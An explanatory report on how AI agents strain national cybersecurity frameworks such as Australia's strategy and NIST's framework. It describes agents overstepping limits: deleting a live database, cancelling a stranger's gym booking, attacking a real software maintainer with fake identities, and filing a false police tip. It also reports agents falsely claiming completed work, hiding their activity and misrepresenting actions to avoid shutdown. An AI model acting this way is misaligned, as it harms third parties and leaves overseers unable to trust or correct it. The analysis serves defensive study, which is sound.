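# The categories of risk that AI poses to national cybersecurity frameworks

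## National cybersecurity frameworks and what they assume

Cybersecurity means keeping data and computer systems confidential, accurate and available to the people who need them. Hospitals, banks and power grids run on similar software, and an attack on one organisation can spread to others, so many governments issue common rules and advice. Together these make up a national cybersecurity framework, which usually has four parts. A strategy sets out what the government wants to achieve and by when. A control catalogue lists protective measures ("controls"), such as installing updates or keeping backups. Incident rules define what counts as a cyber incident, who must report it and to whom. Infrastructure law imposes duties on the owners of essential services, such as electricity and water.

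### Australia: shields, horizons and the Essential Eight

Australia keeps these parts in separate documents. The strategy is the Department of Home Affairs' *2023–2030 Australian Cyber Security Strategy* (2023), which aims to make the country a world leader in cyber security by 2030. It has six "shields", or layers of defence. The first is meant to protect businesses and citizens better and help them recover quickly after an attack. The second is safe technology, meaning digital products that people can trust. The third is sharing threat data so that government and industry can block attacks at scale. The fourth is the protection of critical infrastructure and essential government systems. The fifth covers Australia's own cyber workforce and industry, and the sixth covers its work with neighbouring countries and on international rules.

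The government is building the shields in three phases, or "horizons", listed in the Department of Home Affairs' *Horizon 1 Action Plan* (2023): strengthen the foundations (2023–2025), expand the reach (2026–2028) and lead the frontier (2029–2030). The second phase has had its own action plan since June 2026.

For controls, the best-known Australian text is a short list from the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the country's signals intelligence and cyber defence agency. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Essential Eight explained* (2025) sets out eight measures:

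- patch applications, that is, install the updates that fix their flaws
- patch operating systems
- require multi-factor authentication, a second proof of identity besides the password
- restrict administrative privileges, the powerful accounts that can change a whole system
- apply application control, so that only approved programs can run
- restrict Microsoft Office macros, small programs that travel inside documents
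- harden user applications by switching off risky features
- make regular backups.

The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) first published a maturity model in June 2017 that sets the requirements for implementing the Essential Eight. ASD (2025) describes this deliberately short list as a minimum that will stop most but not all cyberthreats, and refers organisations to the fuller *Information Security Manual* for the rest. On 15 October 2026, ASD launched a successor, *ASD Essentials*, with one chapter each on enterprise IT, operational technology (the systems that run physical equipment) and cloud services. ASD is keeping both frameworks in place during the transition, and organisations must keep meeting their current regulatory obligations until regulators announce changes.

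The infrastructure law is the Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018 (the SOCI Act). Reforms to it, along with stricter requirements for "Systems of National Significance", make up much of the fourth shield. The Department of Home Affairs' *Horizon 2* page describes a plan to look for ways to centralise incident reporting, so that a company could "tell us once" through a single interface.

### The United States: the NIST Cybersecurity Framework

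The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US federal agency that writes technical standards, publishes the American framework as a single document, which organisations outside the United States also use. Version 2.0 of this Cybersecurity Framework (NIST, 2024) sorts all of cybersecurity into six functions: Govern, Identify, Protect, Detect, Respond and Recover.

By the time a thief steals an employee's password, the company has listed its payroll server among the things it must protect (Identify) and limited who can log in to that server and what each person can do there (Protect). Monitoring picks up a login at an odd hour from an unfamiliar place (Detect). The company then locks the account and contains the damage (Respond), and restores the payroll data (Recover). Before any of this, it has decided how much risk it accepts and who has the authority to shut down payroll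 (Govern).

The functions are divided into 22 categories and 106 subcategories. Each subcategory states an outcome, not a method. For example, one outcome is that an organisation defines access permissions in a policy, enforces and reviews them, and follows the principle of least privilege. An organisation can write a "current profile" of the outcomes it now achieves and a "target profile" of those it wants, then plan how to close the gap. Adoption is voluntary unless a government mandates it.

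Unlike the Essential Eight, which names actions, the NIST framework names outcomes. An outcome such as containing an incident can remain the right goal long after the usual way of achieving it has stopped working. NIST states that the framework's functions apply to AI systems, and it publishes a separate framework for AI risks. It is less clear whether the methods organisations use to reach these outcomes still work when the software is an AI agent.

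### AI agents, weights and safeguards

An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called its weights. Developers set these weights by training the model on data rather than by hand. A large language model is trained on text and produces text, and a frontier model is one of the most capable models of any kind at a given time. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access to the model. Others publish the weights, creating an open-weight model that anyone can run and alter.

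Developers usually add training and filters meant to make a model refuse harmful requests. A developer can tighten these safeguards later or cut off an abusive customer as long as it controls the weights, but it can do neither for a copy that someone else has downloaded.

An AI agent is a system built on such a model that plans and takes actions through tools, with little or no human approval of each step. Its operator is the person or organisation that runs it and sets its task and limits. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, guidance that the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes an agent's usual parts as a language model, external tools and data sources, a memory and a planning workflow. Some agents also create sub-agents for parts of a task. Unlike a chatbot's answer, which has no effect until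 a person acts on it, an agent's output may be a command that deletes a file or sends a payment.

Every tool and data source that an operator connects to an agent enlarges its attack surface, the points where an attacker can try to enter or influence a system. The standard remedy is least privilege, the rule that a user or program gets only the access its task requires. In an example from the five countries' guidance, a calendar bot breaks this rule because it can read everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking.

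### The Australian proposal of August 2025

When the Australian government consulted on the second phase of its strategy, it received more than 170 submissions. One came from Good Ancestors, an Australian charity concerned with humanity's long-term future. Good Ancestors' *Horizon 2* (2025) criticised the 2023 strategy for a posture of "watch and wait" towards AI and proposed five AI threats, which 64 experts had rated in a survey, together with a further class of technical weaknesses. The six categories are:

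1. In an unreliable agent action, or agent error, an agent pursues the intended goal incompetently and causes harm, for example by inventing the results of a security test it never ran.
2. In an unauthorised agent action, an agent competently does something its operator did not permit, such as breaking into a confidential database while gathering market research.
3. Novel vulnerabilities are weaknesses that traditional software does not have, among them prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text in what a model reads and the model treats it as an instruction.
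4. Access to dangerous capabilities means that a model supplies specialist knowledge, of advanced hacking for example, to people who lack the expertise.
5. Open-weight misuse occurs when people strip the safeguards from a published model and put it to malicious use.
6. Loss of control is a state in which an AI system acts outside human control and its operator cannot readily stop or correct it.

### Seven working assumptions

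Under the last of these headings, Good Ancestors writes that current frameworks "assume human adversaries with human capabilities and human motivations". The submission does not develop the point, but the usual controls seem to rest on several assumptions of this kind. The seven below are an interpretation, based on what must be true for those controls to work. Neither NIST nor the Australian government states them.

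1. Approved software fails predictably. Application control and NIST's outcome on blocking unauthorised software both place the main security decision at the moment of approval. That is sensible if a program that passed its tests will behave the same way next month, and if a fault recurs under the same conditions so that an engineer can find it. Agents are less obliging. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that an agent may act differently on prompts that appear identical, and may change its behaviour while someone is evaluating it.

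2. A harmful act traces to a human who meant it. The threats in Australia's 2023 strategy are criminals and states, and one of the strategy's actions is to deter them, which requires somebody to deter. Criminal law usually looks for a guilty act and a guilty mind in the same person. Good Ancestors points to the case of a user who gives an agent a lawful goal in good faith, after which the agent gains unauthorised access to a computer to achieve it. There is an act, but the user intended no crime.

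3. Every account belongs to a known person or service. NIST asks organisations to manage the identities of authorised users, services and hardware, to tie each identity to its credentials and to grant permissions accordingly. "Services" already takes in software, so an agent can have an account of its own. The trouble begins when an agent works through an employee's account, or creates sub-agents that appear on nobody's list.

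4. Programs can separate instructions from data. This is probably the least visible of the seven. Restricting macros works because a document without macros is only something to read. A language model, however, receives its operator's orders and the contents of an incoming email as one stream of text. The five countries' guidance describes phishing emails with malicious prompts inside, which could induce an email-monitoring agent to download malware. Such an email need not contain a macro at all.

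5. Skilled attackers are scarce and slow. NIST has organisations rank threats by likelihood as well as impact, and likelihood depends partly on how many people are able to carry out the attack. Time matters too: a two-week deadline for installing a patch is reasonable only if few attackers can exploit the flaw sooner.

6. Dangerous tools can be patched or withdrawn. Two of the Essential Eight are about patching, and NIST expects organisations to maintain, replace or remove software according to risk. Behind both stands a vendor that still controls its product. Nobody could ever recall a criminal's home-made malware, so the assumption was always limited to legitimate products. An open-weight model is a legitimate product that, as Good Ancestors notes, its developer can neither recall nor patch once copies are in circulation.

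7. Operators can stop what they run. NIST's Respond function includes containing an incident and eradicating its cause, and Recover follows from there. Both presuppose that the organisation can see what is happening in time and that its off switch works. According to the five countries' guidance, agents can outpace human monitoring, and an agent may misrepresent its actions to avoid being shut down.

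### Insiders, accidents and other exceptions

The frameworks already depart from these assumptions in places. NIST asks organisations to record internal as well as external threats, monitor their personnel's activity, and separate duties so that no single employee can complete a sensitive task alone. These controls protect against people with authorised access. NIST also asks for protection against environmental threats, such as floods, which involve no intent. Backups, which appear in both NIST's framework and the Essential Eight, can restore a database whether a criminal, an administrator acting by mistake or an AI agent deleted it. The Department of Home Affairs had also noted in 2023 that skills once confined to states were for sale and hire, which weakens the assumption that capable attackers are scarce.

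Each of these exceptions relaxes one assumption and keeps the others. The insider has legitimate access but is still a person with a motive, whom an employer can dismiss and a court can punish. An accident has no culprit, but it does not adapt when a defence blocks it. The agent in Good Ancestors' market-research example combines the two exceptions. It has working access and keeps trying, even though no human wanted the break-in.

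Organisations disagree about how much these frameworks need to be rebuilt. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want organisations to handle AI security within their established frameworks because they consider AI systems fundamentally IT systems that face many of the same threats. In the same guidance, they acknowledge that governance designed for human actors does not always carry over to autonomous agents. Good Ancestors wants the government's crisis plans to treat AI incidents separately from traditional cyber incidents. The agencies' case is stronger for controls that limit damage whatever its cause, such as backups and least privilege, than for controls that depend on a property AI systems lack. For example, blocking macros does not stop a malicious instruction written in plain English, and a patch does not reach a model that a third party has already downloaded and altered.

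## Errors by AI agents

The first category on the Australian list is agent error, in which an agent pursues an intended goal incompetently. Good Ancestors includes fabrication and deception in this category, as well as plain mistakes. An agent can cause harm directly, such as by corrupting a file with a bad command, or by making a false report that somebody later relies on.

Unlike an ordinary software bug, an AI agent's error may not recur when the agent is given the same input again. In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026), a benchmark from the security company Snyk, language models scanned the same code for flaws five times. They found 158 flaws that Snyk's own scanner had also flagged, and 85% of these appeared in all five scans. Of the models' additional reports, 14% appeared in all five scans and about half appeared in only one. Passing a retest is therefore weaker evidence of a fix for an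 agent than for a conventional program.

One way to tell an agent error from an unauthorised action is to ask whether more skill would have prevented the harm. Inventing a security test is an error, because a more skilled agent would have run the test. If an agent breaks into a database to finish its market research, more skill would only help it break in faster, so the break-in is an unauthorised action.

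### The database deletion of July 2025

In the best-known case, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out a coding agent from the software company Replit in July 2025 when the agent deleted a live database. According to Fortune (2025), the database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, and the agent deleted it during a "code and action freeze" meant to prevent any change to live systems. The agent also reportedly fabricated test results and data, according to the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures.

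The agent then told Lemkin that he could not restore the data by rolling the database back to an earlier state. This was false, and Lemkin recovered the data himself. Had he believed the agent, this second error would have made the loss permanent. The OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), a partly AI-generated entry in its incident monitor, wrongly describes the loss as permanent.

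Good Ancestors classifies the case as an unreliable action. That seems right in that wiping the data did not help produce the software Lemkin wanted, but the agent also broke an explicit instruction, so the action was unauthorised too. The agent's explanation that it had "panicked" is weak evidence of the cause, because a language model asked to account for a disaster will produce a plausible account whether or not it is accurate.

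Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced automatic separation of development and live databases, better rollback and a planning-only mode. The first two limit the damage from a deletion, whatever its cause.

### Misread tasks and false reports

The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) and its partner agencies warn that AI agents may misinterpret vague instructions or follow them in ways that defeat their purpose. In their example, an agent told to maximise a system's uptime disables security updates because installing them requires a reboot. A human administrator would probably know to keep the updates on without being told.

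An agent can also misread the material it is reviewing. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which a model was asked to sign off a mathematical proof containing a faulty step. In the runs where it approved the proof, the model had restated the faulty step in its correct, familiar form and so found no error, yet it claimed to have checked the proof line by line. The paper suggests, as an interpretation, that the model recognised the proof instead of verifying it. An agent reviewing a firewall configuration could miss a one-line difference from the standard configuration in the same way.

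The main experiment measured how accurately agents describe their own work. Twelve models carried out five review tasks, including a security audit of a billing service. The scoring was lenient, counting a file as read if one line unique to that file appeared in the agent's tool results. Even so, agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 52.8% of these incomplete runs, the agent explicitly claimed at the end to have reviewed everything, and in another 27.5% it did not disclose the gap. Lack of room cannot explain the omissions in the security audit, because its files filled at most 3.5% of the context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) of any proprietary model tested.

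The researchers had also planted defects in the files, such as a service that stored and returned full payment-card numbers. Agents missed 58% of the defects in runs where they falsely claimed a complete review, compared with 32% in runs where they read something from every file. They missed 77% in runs where they admitted a gap, but their readers at least knew that the review was partial. Smyth and colleagues made the tasks demanding because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour, so these rates do not apply to all agent work.

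*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) is a better guide to everyday work. It examined 435 reports that coding agents had written for real developers and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of them. Many of these claims appeared alongside genuine work. In one case, an agent submitted a fix and reported the live system "deployed and healthy". The health check was real, but it covered the previous version because the fix was not yet running. An organisation that based its patching records on such reports would list a flaw as fixed while attackers could still exploit it.

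Asking an agent to check its own work may not help. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), an analysis of 20,574 coding sessions, describes a developer who asked an agent to verify a feature item by item. The agent answered that all 10 tasks were complete, but the developer's next message reported that the feature had crashed because a database column did not exist.

Claims of success seem to need more scrutiny than admissions of failure. *AgentSWE* (2026), a test of agents that build other agents, compared the builders' final reports with the record of what they had done. The record contradicted nine reports, all of which claimed completion, and none of the 21 that admitted partial completion or failure. The sample is small, and pessimistic reports can also be false, as the Replit agent's wrong statement about rollback shows.

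It is less certain why agents do this. Smyth and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that training rewards agents for appearing to finish their work, since a grader who reads only a summary cannot tell whether the work was done. They note that OpenAI had rewarded an earlier model, o3, for admitting failure on impossible tasks, and that the company's later GPT-5.6 models still gave misleading accounts in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews.

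Checking reports against activity logs is more promising. Yang and colleagues built a detector that breaks a report into claims and compares each with the agent's recorded actions. It caught 87% of the false claims, and 91% of its alarms were correct. The same underlying model caught 60% when simply asked to look for false claims in the same records.

### Errors passed between agents

When several agents work together, one agent's false report becomes another agent's input, so the whole system can fail badly even if no single component does. ASD and its partners call this a cascading failure. In their scenario, a small flaw in coordination makes agents hand unclear subtasks back and forth until the system runs short of resources. Some agents then invent outputs, which agents further down the chain accept as true.

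AI agents can amplify, weaken or correct an error as it spreads between them, according to *From Local Errors to System Failures* (Yu, Lu and colleagues, 2026). The paper presents a model that uses each agent's measured responses to predict how an error will spread. Across the three language models tested, its predictions had an average rank correlation of 0.84 with the observed outcomes, compared with 0.47 for a simpler statistical method.

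When Smyth and colleagues required six models to divide the work among sub-agents, the share of planted defects that the reviews reported rose from 50% to 70%, and false claims of a complete review fell from 34.5% of all runs to 16.3%. Among incomplete reviews, however, the share that misled the reader rose from 81% to 94%.

### The arithmetic of long tasks

Small error rates matter more as tasks get longer. If each step succeeds with probability p, and the steps are independent, then all n steps succeed with probability pⁿ. An agent that is 99% reliable at each step would therefore complete a 100-step task without error only about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰).

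| Reliability per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Each tenfold increase in length requires roughly a tenfold cut in the error rate to keep the same chance of success.

The formula also assumes that any failed step ruins the task, though an agent can often read the error message and try again. But an early mistake that nobody notices can make every later step more likely to fail. Because the formula treats failures as independent, it ignores the possibility that they cluster in a few tasks. If every step failed in one task out of a hundred and no step failed in the other 99, reliability per step would still be 99%, but the agent would complete 99% of its tasks instead of 37%.

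*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) found that model failures cluster in practice. It tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as counting objects in a picture. The questions came in groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96–98% correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 86% when a model had to answer all four variants correctly four times each, or 16 correct answers in a row.

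Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was right 95.6% of the time on a single try, and right on all sixteen tries 80.5% of the time. That is a large drop, but if the tries were independent, all sixteen would succeed only about 49% of the time. The model's wrong answers were concentrated on particular questions, which it tended to get wrong repeatedly.

Models from different companies also tend to fail on the same tasks. In one group of spatial puzzles, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. Shared failures weaken the common safeguard of having a second model check the first. Two checkers that each miss 1% of errors would together miss 0.01% if their failures were independent, but could miss nearly 1% if they miss mostly the same errors.

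The finding that a single-try score can hide a lot of inconsistency also applies to security work. But the 86% figure does not estimate how agents perform on that work, because Kelly and colleagues picked questions that had already made some model fail, allowed no tools, and traced 73% of the wrong answers to visual perception.

### AI agents as cyber defenders

Companies already sell agents that watch networks, look for vulnerabilities and test defences. Good Ancestors warns that such agents may report a false security status with full confidence, and gives the example of an invented security test. An organisation that wrongly believes its systems have passed a test has less reason to look again for flaws. If it uses the result in a NIST profile of the outcomes it now achieves, the profile will also be wrong.

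AI agents can miss signs of an attack when they investigate security alerts. This work is normally done by analysts in a security operations centre, the team that monitors an organisation's systems, and most of the alerts they sort through are harmless. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) tested agents of five standard designs on this job. The agents investigated 1,247 alerts from a replayed four-day attack, 225 of them related to the attack. Every design missed at least 40% of the attack alerts, and the worst missed 70%.

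The investigation records suggest that one cause of these errors is that agents read too much into empty search results. When an agent's searches returned no records, four of the five designs dismissed at least 88% of the real attack alerts, although an empty result shows only that one particular search found nothing. When one design reviewed its own decisions, it corrected 16 wrong ones but overturned 79 correct ones.

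Tsegai and colleagues then built a system in which one agent commits to a decision, a second challenges it and a third judges between them. The system requires stronger evidence to close an alert than to escalate it. It missed 3.1% of the attack alerts and sent 18.4% of all alerts to human analysts, somewhat more than the standard designs. The result is encouraging, but they tested the system on the same alerts that had inspired its design, and 220 of the 225 attack alerts came from just two kinds of web scanning.

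Running an agent several times does not correct every omission. *The History Is the Detector* (2026), a study of AI vulnerability scanning, reports that ten identical scans of one software library each produced between 125 and 147 findings, and each repeat added fewer new ones. Only five of 21 vulnerabilities that came to light later had reached the AI checking stage, so repeating that stage could not have found the other 16.

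The Australian Signals Directorate's *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence* advises that AI should support defenders, not replace human judgment. It recommends that organisations verify AI outputs against evidence and require human approval for high-impact actions, including destructive ones such as rolling back data. It also warns of overreliance and oversight fatigue, which can affect the people who give that approval.

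The advice on using agents is not entirely consistent. In joint guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) and its partners tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, but little of the work in a security operations centre fits that description. In a later statement, ASD (2026) called agents a potential "force multiplier" for defenders and recommended starting with lower-risk uses, then extending autonomy as confidence grows. The two recommendations are compatible only if an organisation can measure when that confidence is justified.

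### The comparison with human analysts

An AI agent that makes errors may still outperform human analysts, who also make mistakes and work under time pressure. In *SIR-Bench* (2026), an agent detected 97.1% of true attacks, missing 14 of 475, while experienced analysts detected 85–90% in operational data. The agent's ability to reject false alarms was within the human range. However, the human figures came from other cases, so the comparison is indirect.

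Having people review an AI system's alerts can reduce the share of attacks detected. *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026) calculates the effect of review by analysts who recognise 90% of attacks. Moving from minimal to full review cuts the false-alarm rate from 12.6% to 0.7%, but detection falls from 97.1% to 88.5% because the analysts wrongly dismiss some real attacks. The calculation uses assumed error rates and treats human review only as a filter. Reviewers who can search for further evidence might do better.

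*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) suggests a workable division of labour between AI agents and security analysts. During 14 months of fieldwork in a university's security operations centre, the researchers built an agent that gathers evidence and drafts reports. Analysts reused its output in more than 90% of cases, and its heaviest users saved an estimated 30–50% of their time. Reuse does not prove accuracy, since a busy analyst may also accept a wrong draft. But the agent presented its evidence in a form that analysts could check, and it could only read data, so a failed run wasted an investigation without changing anything on the network.

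A fair comparison would test people and agents on the same alerts under the same time limits, and record which attacks each side misses as well as how many. An analyst's blind spot affects the alerts that analyst handles, but if many organisations buy agents built on the same model, a blind spot in that model affects all of them at once. The shared failures that Kelly and colleagues found suggest that buying from a competitor may not remove it.

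## Actions an AI agent was not authorised to take

An AI agent takes an unauthorised action when it competently does something its operator did not permit, without an attacker manipulating it. Good Ancestors gives examples from security work. An agent that monitors a company's own network might start probing other organisations' systems for weaknesses, which could break the law. An agent that responds to security incidents might deploy defences outside its remit.

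In most known cases, the agent pursued the goal its operator had set but chose a means the operator would have refused. The charity Good Ancestors defines the category as the competent pursuit of an unintended goal, which would exclude many of these cases. Its own example, an agent that breaks into databases to complete its market research, follows the same pattern. A definition based on whether the agent had permission covers these cases.

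Many unauthorised actions are examples of specification gaming, in which an agent meets the letter of a goal but conflicts with the intention behind it. A goal stated in words leaves out most of what the speaker takes for granted. Someone who asks an assistant for a seat on a full train does not add that it must not remove another passenger. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) example of the agent that disables security updates to maximise uptime is a borderline case. The agent did its task effectively, but if understanding the operator counts as a skill, this is an agent error because the agent lacked that skill.

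### The gym booking of August 2026

On 10 August 2026, the Australian broadcaster ABC News reported an incident that Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) calls the country's first known autonomous AI hack. A man identified as Andrew, who works at an Australian AI firm, was tired of booking his morning workouts. According to the Australian Computer Society (ACS), he gave the task to OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) identifies the underlying model as Anthropic's Opus 4.6.

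The agent got around the gym's booking limits and reserved classes earlier than the gym would normally have allowed, by weeks according to Cyber Daily's *Fitness phreak* (2026) and by months according to Axios. Andrew became suspicious when the agent told him about these bookings.

Andrew was also fourth on the waitlist for a class later that week, according to *AI Genie in the Wild* by the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026). He asked the agent whether it was possible to move him to the top. The agent found that the booking system let any customer cancel another customer's reservation. It tried this on the person in first place, and the cancellation went through, moving Andrew up to third.

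Andrew told the agent to undo the change, but it had no way to restore the other customer, who would have to rejoin at the back of the list. The agent apologised and promised to use a dry run next time. It had described the removal as a test, but because it ran the test on a live system, the effect on the customer was the same as a real removal. Besides acting without authorisation, the agent made an error by not checking whether it could reverse the cancellation before making it.

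The next day, ASD (2026) classified the case as an example of "goal misalignment and unintended behaviour" and pointed to specification gaming. It repeated its advice to keep agents to low-risk tasks and told individuals to have a person approve an agent's actions, particularly where they may affect other users or third-party services. Booking a gym class looks like a low-risk task, so keeping to such tasks would not have helped Andrew, but requiring the agent to ask before it cancelled anything would have.

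The weakness was an ordinary software flaw, and ASD also told the makers of online services to scan for such flaws and check who is using their systems. A customer with some technical skill could presumably have exploited this one at any time, but few people would attack a booking system to get into a fitness class. With an agent, the attempt takes little effort, and the user may not know it is happening.

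### The AISI test incident of July 2026

A more serious incident had come to light two weeks earlier, on 28 July 2026, when the security team at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, noticed unusual data leaving a research system. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how agents taking a security test had acted against real people and organisations. The agents were supposed to solve a security challenge on a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access open and switched off the developers' misuse filters, so the agents did not need to break out of their test environment.

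AISI ran the challenge 122 times with seven models and counted 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, spread across 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and the other two came from one of the 35 runs of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) adds that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five. That rate is more informative than the total of 19, because most of those actions belonged to one sustained line of activity by a single agent.

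In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It created fake identities to press the project's maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly questioned the submission, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It also left messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused its accounts and files.

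The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no resulting real-world harm. But it acknowledges that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided, and more because of human vigilance than any technical barrier. AISI says this was the first time it had seen risks from autonomy and deception appear so clearly in the real world without specific prompting.

### Replaying the attack

Mythos 5 had referred to the people it was targeting as "personas", which suggested that it might have mistaken real people for characters in an exercise. If so, correcting that mistake should have stopped it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this for AISI by replaying the incident in a simulation. They added as many as 16 pieces of information to the agent's notes, stating or suggesting that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the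 test.

Once about four of the additions were in place, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Yet even with all 16 in place, it still went ahead with the attack in every run observed. An operator therefore cannot rely on an agent's answers about right and wrong to predict its behaviour during a task.

Five other models frequently attacked in situations where, when asked, they answered that an attack would harm real people. This result depends partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models, all from Anthropic, showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions.

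Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Mythos 5 engages in "motivated reasoning", meaning it tends to reach whatever conclusion lets it continue. For example, it took a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI agent, although human programmers use such files too. Carelessness should produce mistakes in both directions, but every clearly invalid argument the researchers found supported the view that the maintainer was simulated. The researchers suspect the model reasons this way because its training favoured completing tasks, but they lacked the information about that training to test the idea.

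They then ran eight models through 100 other simulated security challenges and recorded how often each tried to deliver malicious code to a third party outside the task. They also examined the models' written reasoning to see why they did not try this in the remaining runs.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
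| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5, the two models with zeros at the bottom, held back for different reasons. GPT-5.5 did so mainly because it ran into obstacles or expected to, so a more capable model with the same inclinations might have gone further. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be wrong or out of scope, which is more reassuring.

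Even so, the newer Anthropic models often raised the possibility that they were being tested, while Mythos 5 did so in only 2% of runs. The researchers therefore cannot tell how much of the improvement would carry over to real work. GPT-6 Astra's result is also hard to interpret, because in 89% of its runs it stated that its tool results were fabricated. It may behave differently when it takes its surroundings to be real.

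### Forms, fees and a false police tip

AI agents can take unauthorised actions without attacking anyone. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes four kinds of unauthorised action by Claude models on real websites. The models exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms they should not have, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to get past limits on their own browsing tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and the behaviour much less severe than the break-ins it had disclosed earlier.

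The best-known case began on 18 July, when Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page described an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and included a police tip form. The model filled in the form, writing that it might have information and had seen someone "matching the description" near the scene. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) notes that the page did not describe a perpetrator.

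The website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police learned of it only when Anthropic alerted them on 7 October, more than eleven weeks later. They called the delay "unacceptable". Anthropic has switched off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

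Whether the tip was unauthorised depends on what counts as permission. Anthropic had barred Haiku from logging in, opening accounts, giving out personal data, buying things and making destructive submissions, but had not barred it from submitting forms. Haiku stayed within its instructions if an agent may do anything nobody has forbidden, but not if it may do only what its operator has allowed or would plainly accept. The second reading is closer to how employers treat staff. They expect staff not to send invented evidence to the police, even without a written rule against it.

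Anthropic attributes most of the October cases to "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it cannot complete a task as given. AISI likewise found that its agents had acted to complete the challenge they were set. The gym agent's behaviour fits the same description.

Serious cases still seem rare. For a September 2026 assessment, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts of its models' activity and found four incidents, all during security exercises, in which Claude had broken into outside systems. It found no others of similar or worse severity. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, when nobody has told the model to attack anything. The gym case is a small exception, since Andrew had asked for help with a fitness class.

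### The missing guilty mind

Neither Andrew nor AISI wanted to harm a stranger, so it is not obvious who, if anyone, should answer for what their agents did. Good Ancestors had warned in 2025 that agents could create inadvertent "cyber criminals" and that existing offences may struggle to deal with them. Spelled out, the problem has five steps:

1. A serious computer offence normally requires both a guilty act (*actus reus*), such as gaining unauthorised access, and a guilty mind (*mens rea*), such as knowing that the access is unauthorised.
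2. The agent carried out the act.
3. The agent is not a person in law, so a court cannot convict it.
4. The user had a lawful goal and neither intended the unauthorised access nor knew about it.
5. Nobody therefore meets both requirements.

A court could reject the second step by treating the agent as a tool and its act as the user's own. The law already does something similar when it holds an adult responsible for sending a young child to steal. But that adult wants the theft to happen. Treating the agent's act as Andrew's would establish the guilty act but not the guilty mind, so the argument depends on the fourth step.

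Recklessness could fill part of the gap. Broadly, a person is reckless if they know of a substantial risk and take it without justification. Recklessness is enough for some elements of some offences, but other offences require intention or knowledge. When Andrew made his first request, he had no obvious reason to expect a hack. By the time he asked about the waitlist, he had seen the agent get around the booking limits, and a prosecutor could argue that he was on notice. The defence could reply that he had only asked whether a move was possible, that the early bookings gave little warning that the agent would remove another customer, and that he tried to reverse the removal at once. The defence seems to have the better argument, but that argument will weaken as such cases become widely known.

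AISI's position is different because it is an expert operator. It says it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and was too slow to revisit that judgment. It also says it did not anticipate that agents would target real people. If that is true, recklessness would be hard to show, because it requires awareness of the risk. Another laboratory that repeated the set-up today could less easily claim it had no warning.

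The test for negligence is whether a reasonable person would have taken more care, so it does not require awareness. Official advice such as ASD's could help a court decide what care was reasonable. However, criminal law punishes simple negligence only in limited circumstances, and a civil claim usually needs a loss worth suing over. Losing a place on a gym waitlist is unlikely to meet that standard, though a cancelled hospital appointment might. The company behind the booking software could also face a negligence claim, because its system did not check who was cancelling a reservation.

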